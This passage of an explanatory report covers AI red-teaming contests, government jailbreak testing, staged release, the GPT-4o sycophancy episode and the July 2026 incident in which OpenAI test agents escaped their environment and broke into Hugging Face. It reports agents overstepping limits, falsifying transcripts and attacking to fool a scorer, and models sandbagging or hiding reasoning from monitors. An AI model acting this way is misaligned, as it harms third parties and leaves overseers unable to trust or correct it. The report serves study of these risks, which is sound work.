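Gray Swan later ran a harder contest, in which participants could reach an agent only through material it was reading, such as an email, and usually had to leave no sign of the attack in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Despite these limits, the success rate of 3.2% was almost the same as before.

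The 13 models in this contest differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attack attempts and in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. Resisting attack in most scenarios is progress over 2025, but Opus 4.5 faced only about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 82,000 per model in the first contest.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty that Reflection is co-sponsoring with other developers.

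Discoveries slow down in software bounties, but in the harder agent contest, successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts. The contest counted every success, even when it reused an old idea with small changes, so the rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. One participant submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

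Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. If so, a large contest may help mainly because it is more likely to attract one of them, even if the organizers don't know in advance who they are.

### Government testers with inside access

Government teams are much smaller than these crowds but can see far more. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws CAISI found that, under some circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about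 them.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. By August it had sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its rules. OpenAI does not say how long these fixes took.

For this work, OpenAI gave the UK institute:

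- prototypes of safeguards it had not released
- versions of its models with some safeguards removed
- its internal policies on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users
- the option of having individual defenses switched off during tests

Anthropic gave both institutes much the same, along with a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the institutes found several universal jailbreaks, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of the underlying weaknesses. It redesigned the safeguards after one jailbreak because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. Anthropic gives no repair times either.

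OpenAI thinks some of the failures would have been much harder to find without inside access. The results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a criminal could have found the same flaws, but good evidence that access helps a skilled team, as it did in the auditing games.

Both accounts come from companies that could choose which findings to publish. NIST and UK AISI referred readers to both accounts, so there is little reason to doubt the individual findings. But readers can't tell from a selection of repaired flaws how many others the companies left unfixed.

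UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though some took more effort than others, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. Safeguards had improved much less in other subjects and at some other companies.

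The institute's results in 2026 were similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says that companies usually "try to fix it, report something back to us." If the team can't test the fix itself, it has to rely on the company's report.

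In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI used a different measure: how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every subject, and $24 was enough for hacking alone.

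These figures apply only to FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker would do better. The comparison between companies is still useful because an attacker can choose the weakest model. Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, so a company could report steady improvement and still be far behind its rivals.

### Who the testers are

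There is little direct evidence on whether people with different backgrounds find different flaws in AI models. Most of the research is about which groups are missing from red teams. *STAR* (2024) notes that in earlier red-teaming studies most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women. It also draws on research in which people's race, gender and region affected whether they judged an answer to be harmful. More varied testers might therefore report flaws that others had seen and dismissed. This research doesn't show whether they would also provoke harmful answers that nobody else had.

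The case for testing in more languages is stronger. Most red-teaming is in English, and *Anecdoctoring* (2025) links this to differences in how safely models behave in other languages. Translating English tests does not solve the problem for disinformation, because false stories differ between cultures as well as languages. Members of a team that works only in English will tend to miss the same flaws, however large the team is.

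Red-teamers' expertise also matters. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 researchers who do red-teaming. None had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science, although several of the harms they tested for depend on law or culture.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows what a team with mixed expertise can do. At first the team thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defenses stood in the way. It got past those defenses by combining ordinary computer security with knowledge of how AI agents fail. A team with only one of these skills might have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

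Automated testers add another kind of variety. In an early experiment, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) found that people and AI systems tended to expose different failures. The AI testers could also keep repeating one idea. In one set of tests, 78% of the questions contained the same word.

Companies now automate red-teaming on a far larger scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but it also brought in human experts and outside testers. People still seem to improve the search. For some of the models that FAR.AI tested, an expert who learned from the automated results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

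Variety also helps defenders. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's own activations. The probe and a classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and together they blocked more attacks than the two classifiers. Littlewood and Miller's formula predicts this kind of gain.

### Testers without an invitation

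The testers in these programs had permission, but someone who tests a model on their own initiative may be breaking its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A careful researcher's activity also looks much like an attacker's in the company's monitoring systems.

OpenAI's account of the UK tests shows how serious this obstacle is. The company switched off its system for banning accounts so that the institute could work. Toward the end, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI expected an ordinary user to be banned before finishing. Such bans help defend against criminals, but they would also stop an unpaid researcher from finding the same flaw and reporting it.

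Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues argued that the research programs companies already ran were no substitute, partly because a company that chooses its own critics can favor friendly ones.

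A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because it covers only people who follow the rules, and a court can look at what someone did with a finding. Account protection is harder, since the company has to decide whom to protect while the testing is under way. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or at least giving suspended researchers a proper way to appeal. Vetting would bring back some of the selection the proposal was meant to avoid, but an independent body would do it instead of the company.

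Money is another barrier. The invited bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work and the open challenge about $15, and the $55,000 from the open challenge went to just four entries. This is cheap for the company, but people who need a steady income can't rely on it, which probably narrows who takes part.

Companies have adopted some of these ideas in a limited form. In May 2025 Anthropic started an invitation-only bug bounty for its classifiers that people could apply to join. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks concerned biological threats. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, addresses them and tests again. These measures are useful for reporting particular flaws but much narrower than a general promise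 to protect good-faith research.

Longpre and colleagues returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), asking what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They called for standard report forms, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a flaw in one company's AI model may also exist in its rivals' models, whereas coordinated disclosure in ordinary software often involves only one maker.

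In the agent contests, Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Other developers therefore most need to hear about the flaws that are hardest to find.

Sharing attacks widely is risky, since any recipient could leak one that works. UK AISI also points out that nobody can patch copies of a model whose weights are already public. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, none of which worked on any closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes. Anthropic therefore received the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, but its competitors did not, even though many of those attacks would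 have worked on their models too. The two institutes could warn those competitors.

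## Staged access to new models

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy and that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that those tests had generally looked good. The company had tried the model on large sets of standard questions and with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it.

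Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said this one's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was badly suited to this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. People often like a model that agrees with them, so the ratings could favor sycophancy in both training and the trial. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

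Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the flawed version reached many people in just a few days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

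### What a crowd can find

Mass use is very good at exposing rare flaws. If a flaw appears in one conversation in a million, a company that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, the flaw will appear about 500 times a week.

Large groups of people also use a model in ways its developer didn't plan for. OpenAI admitted it had not focused on people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

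GPT-4o's flattery was hard to recognize from one conversation, even though it wasn't rare. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain until they find out that other people's plans get the same praise. Millions of users can compare responses in public, which people in a small trial usually can't do.

Public use is a poor way to find flaws that do great harm the first time they are exploited. If someone can get a model to help build a biological weapon, the first person to discover this may want the weapon and not report the flaw. Slow harms can also go unreported, since a lonely person who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may enjoy using it for months. If training has taught a model to conceal an aim, as in the auditing games, ordinary users are unlikely to discover it.

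Staged access, opening a new model to successively larger groups, is a compromise between withholding the model and releasing it to everyone at once. Suppose a flaw harms one user in a million each week, and the company needs a week to notice and fix it. Releasing the model to all 500 million users at once would harm about 500 people. Starting with 1% of them would harm about five, and the company could still learn from those cases.

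But it has to recognize those cases. OpenAI had, in a sense, staged the GPT-4o update, but it learned nothing from the first stage because it was measuring approval. Afterward it said it would let testers' doubts block a launch and might add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had said little about the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out that something was different.

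### GPT-2

OpenAI first tried staged release on a large scale in 2019. That February it published a smaller version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, and held back the full version because it feared misuse. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. GPT-2 could do very little by current standards. *Too dangerous to release* describes it as able to complete rudimentary sentences.

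During those nine months OpenAI worked with researchers at Cornell and three other institutions. They studied the model itself, including whether readers believed its text, how extremists might use it and what biases it had. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The fears may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. We can't tell which from one release. The delay also gave less protection than it seemed to, because in August two recent Brown University graduates announced that they had trained their own version of the full model. And because OpenAI was publishing the weights, it could not have reversed any stage of the release the way it did with GPT-4o.

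### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to models because the models could help hackers. The first outsiders to use them had quite different tasks from the researchers who studied GPT-2.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Misleading text | Hacking | Hacking |
| Early users with special access | Academic researchers | About 50 organizations that build or run important software | A small group that protects critical systems |
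| Their main task | Study the model | Find flaws in their own software | Defend systems using its full hacking abilities |
| Next step | Everyone, after nine months | About 150 more organizations, after eight weeks | Paying customers within days, with limits on hacking |

Nolan (2026) reported in April that Anthropic worried Mythos Preview would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company therefore gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, whose named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by running the model on their code.

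This succeeded as a review of software but was much more limited as a review of Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's documentation, says that partners could use it only for cybersecurity. A partner would probably notice if the model damaged its code, but had no occasion to learn whether it flattered lonely people or favored a politician. Two hundred organizations can provide many more reviewers than a company's own safety team, but these all had reason to look at the same small part of the model's behavior.

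People without access to Mythos had to take its danger largely on trust. *Too dangerous to release* notes that researchers in this position could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified. It also quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thought the model seemed to be a "big deal".

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that access restrictions continued with the first model's successors. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, aiming to open it up later. Access then stopped, and Anthropic restored it for some American organizations after the US government approved. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a small set of organizations.

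Anthropic also sells a line of public models called Claude Fable. The US government shut down access to one of them, Fable 5, days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that allowed it to be used for hacking, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. If the flaw was real, it came to light quickly. But a company that could lose a product over one report has less reason to welcome reports, and according to the article, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer.

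OpenAI first warned about Astra on August 7, in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told the White House it would delay the release.

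By September 1, OpenAI was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built around 20 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. Organizations in its Daybreak Access program got access first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This head start could not have protected paying customers from any flaw that took longer than those few days to appear.

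The limits on hacking were tighter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed for these testers before expanding access. That could show whether the safeguards hindered defenders, but OpenAI left the search for flaws mainly to government agencies, AI safety organizations, red-teamers and others.

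OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

This makes one of the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, left less evidence in its reasoning, or both. OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it asked for it, which favors the first explanation. Outsiders could at least consider the question, because OpenAI had published both results. A company has much less reason to publish such results about a model it never releases.

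### How far ahead the internal models are

In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed a lag of three to nine months. In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimated the gap at Anthropic from a METR chart comparing Anthropic's internal and public models. From late February to late September, the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead on a capability index called AECI. The gap was 5.4 points after allowing for the time when Fable was unavailable.

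Converting points to months requires knowing how fast the index was rising. A 5-point gap would match Kokotajlo's range if the index was rising by 0.6 to 1.7 points a month. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so smaller teams may have had it earlier. The estimate also depends on what counts as public, since about 50 outside organizations had access to Mythos Preview from April.

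In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the gap between internal and public models will probably grow. If AI speeds up research, a delay of the same number of months will mean a larger difference in ability. The delay may also get longer. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers, and train the model on things its researchers don't need, such as making slides. A company racing to build the next model may decide that this is a waste of time. It may also fear that the public or the government will turn against it if each release threatens more jobs.

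These are reasons to expect a change, but Patel doesn't show that it has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic still have a reason not to change, because they need revenue from customers to pay for their computers, and a rival that releases a better model can take those customers away.

### Should some models stay internal?

Mills reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some people in the debate want to keep such models internal, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors to read.

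The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But the companies did not dismiss the concern when they replied. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

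Anthropic's point matters because keeping a model internal protects the public from malicious users but does much less to prevent harm by the model itself. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at both companies, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

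Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. Brinton's simpler version would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build its own successor. Patel compares keeping such a model for research to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because the dog can't be trusted in the park. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be relied on to catch it tampering with the next model's training data.

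This argument is convincing when a company holds a model back because it can't control the model. It is weaker when the worry is misuse, because a model that does whatever its users ask could be disastrous in public but fairly safe among a few hundred trusted researchers. Patel also accepts that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. The public would then never see the model do the work Patel considers most dangerous, and 90 days of public use would reveal little about how it behaves when doing that work.

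Another plan would give safety testing more time rather than more people. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Longer periods might be necessary as models improve, because some problems appear only when many copies work together or when a task takes a long time. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a company needs a repaired model to stop a harmful one.

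The fingerprint would make it hard for a company to test one version and use another. But the same employees would do the testing, so a longer wait would help mainly with flaws they could recognize. In GPT-4o's case, another month of reviewing the same ratings might not have changed anything.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo is concerned with AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he sorts failures to give an AI system the right aims by whether the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem.

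Engineers can usually recover from a failure when the system does nothing to hide its faults. Kokotajlo points out that SpaceX's rockets have kept blowing up even though the company simulates them in great detail. The engineers then correct their simulations and try again. AI developers understand their systems far less well. They have no equivalent of the laws of physics for predicting what aims a model will pick up in training, and they can't reliably measure those aims afterward, so Kokotajlo expects surprises. If a very capable model has wide access to a company's systems and works to prevent its own correction, the developers may not get a second attempt.

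That is why the number of reviewers matters so much to Kokotajlo. He expects it to be small, partly because AI can do more of the research, so a secret project now needs fewer people. Involving the government might not help much, because the White House lacks the expertise to judge whether a system is safe and would see every outside expert as a possible leak. Kokotajlo recalls that the Manhattan Project was hidden more successfully from Congress than from Stalin.

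He thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose each of 30 insiders has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 3%. Now suppose the company also admits the ten thousand researchers Kokotajlo proposes, and that each is only a tenth as likely to find the flaw because they can't see inside the model. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

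1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

This is optimistic, since real reviewers share blind spots. It also assumes that outsiders can find the flaw by sending messages to the model. Even many more black-box auditors might not have found the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. Ten thousand people would help much more with flaws that show up in unusual conversations than with ones that leave a trace only in the training data.

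Kokotajlo also wants companies to let employees criticize the official safety case in public without approval. This requires no new access to the models, and it would help with the last of the five steps. The same few executives would still make the decisions, as he admits, but they would hear from more people first.

### Racing, theft and misuse

One objection to openness is that it speeds up a race that the least careful developer may win. Kokotajlo answers that the race is happening anyway and that China's spies will keep up with it. His answer works less well for other American companies, which are not as good at spying as governments. They could learn from a published test score that an approach is worth copying, and use the score to help raise money to copy it.

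Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) pointed out in June that mandatory delays could slow American companies but not Chinese ones. It also reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity in two separate evaluations. If that was right, it also weakened the case for restricting American models, since defenders get less of a head start when attackers can use something just as good. Astra came out later and was a large advance, so the comparison may already be out of date.

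Theft is a weaker objection to Kokotajlo's plan because the researchers would use the models remotely and never receive the weights. They could still train a competing model on the answers they collected, and each account would give hackers another way in.

Misuse is harder to deal with. If one in 1,000 researchers had bad intentions, a group of 10,000 would include ten of them. The company would have to rely on monitoring what people did, instead of trusting everyone who had passed a background check. Kokotajlo proposes heavy monitoring, but a model that is hard to control may also be hard to monitor.

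The researchers might also publish what they found. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favors defenders. The balance depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway and how well each side can use it. It also depends on how much effort will go into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread.

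Software usually does well on the last two points, because the maker can write a patch and users can install it. Some harms from AI have no such remedy. If a paper explains how to generate convincing fraudulent messages, defending against them may require millions of people to become more suspicious of their mail. Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally also assumes that defenders can repair the flaws they find.

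Flaws in the models themselves fall somewhere in between. A company that runs a model on its own computers can sometimes repair it faster than ordinary software, because customers don't have to install anything. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o and ChatGPT Agent in about a day each. But it repaired GPT-4o by going back to an earlier version, which was possible only because it had one that behaved better. There may be no quick repair for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, or on weights people have already downloaded. Publishing the full method would then help attackers as long as those models stay in use, so a researcher may do better to warn the developers privately and tell the public only that the flaw exists.

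## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal-only model. OpenAI took a week to realize what had happened, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

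### Who noticed what

Most of the dates below come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and some forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Responders traced this to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
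| July 4–5 | The server that held the board failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It shut the intruder out |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders stopped the test |
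| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | The two companies compared evidence and made the link |

The responders on June 27 came closest to understanding the problem in time. They knew that agents were leaving each other messages and using the server to reach other parts of the network, but they didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.

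After the outage, responders discovered that agents had control of a server, and repaired it. But OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Agents set up a new board the day after testing resumed.

If each of the three warnings had an independent 50% chance of leading someone to halt the tests for good, all three would fail one time in eight. This could have been bad luck, but OpenAI's report suggests a common cause. Misbehavior by agents did not fit neatly into the company's categories for safety or security incidents, and understanding it could take specialists from several teams. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must join a response and who can stop a test. The alerts also came on weekends (June 27, July 5 and July 19), when the right specialists were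 probably less likely to be at work.

OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On June 27 the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. Even on July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, and agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems in the meantime.

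Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it. The company then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so it switched to a model with public weights that it could run itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model it was or who was running it. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

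OpenAI read the announcement but did not suspect its own agents. The July 19 alert was about an attack on OpenAI's systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had evidence that the other needed to make sense of the attack. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

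### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's own report.

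OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehavior.

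The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behavior had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation, so the outsiders could not examine why staff had missed the early warnings. Almost all the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. The company's account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but no independent party has checked whether it is complete.

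OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the outsiders' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR could point out important cuts, and it wrote that OpenAI had made none beyond those marked in the text. One marked cut concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

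The investigators could not use the main model either. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. That was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun it under different conditions to find out what had caused the behavior.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, the system and its documentation, and information about the agents' tools. The outsiders eventually got most of the relevant logs, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on staff to find and hand over the data.

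### What the last visit changed

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found most of them by searching for known signs of the break-in. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents.

To check how much activity the transcripts missed, they took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they traced only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

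After their first visit, the investigators had asked for broader data, but they agreed to go ahead with what they had when OpenAI said this would take much longer to prepare. For the last visit, OpenAI simply searched for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators had already seen. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and concluded that they now had over 90% of the activity on the board.

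After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. The fuller data showed large projects in which some agents assigned work to others. It also showed that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, all apparently in small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed these changes.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had found the answers by the permitted method, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

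The first set of transcripts could easily have misled the investigators, whether or not OpenAI intended it. A search for known signs of a break-in will find the break-in but may miss the earlier work that explains it. When a company selects records based on its current theory of an incident, it is harder for outsiders to discover that the theory is wrong.

Even with the right records, nobody could have read them all. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read one. Reading the whole set would have taken about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

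The investigators therefore relied on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol. Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol review the case again, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behavior sound too worrying.

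One would expect a shared blind spot like this when a model reviews copies of itself. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

The agents themselves could have reported the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and a few limited what they did because of ethical concerns. But investigators who searched all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could at least give agents a way to report trouble.

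### Was the inquiry independent?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with letting outsiders investigate, but objected that a company with a great deal at stake had chosen the investigators and what they saw. Three people had six days to examine an attack that hundreds of agents had carried out over several days. The activity also began weeks before the period they could study and continued after it.

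Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI's report also contained less technical evidence than the one Hugging Face had published in July. Without these details, other experts can't easily check OpenAI's explanation.

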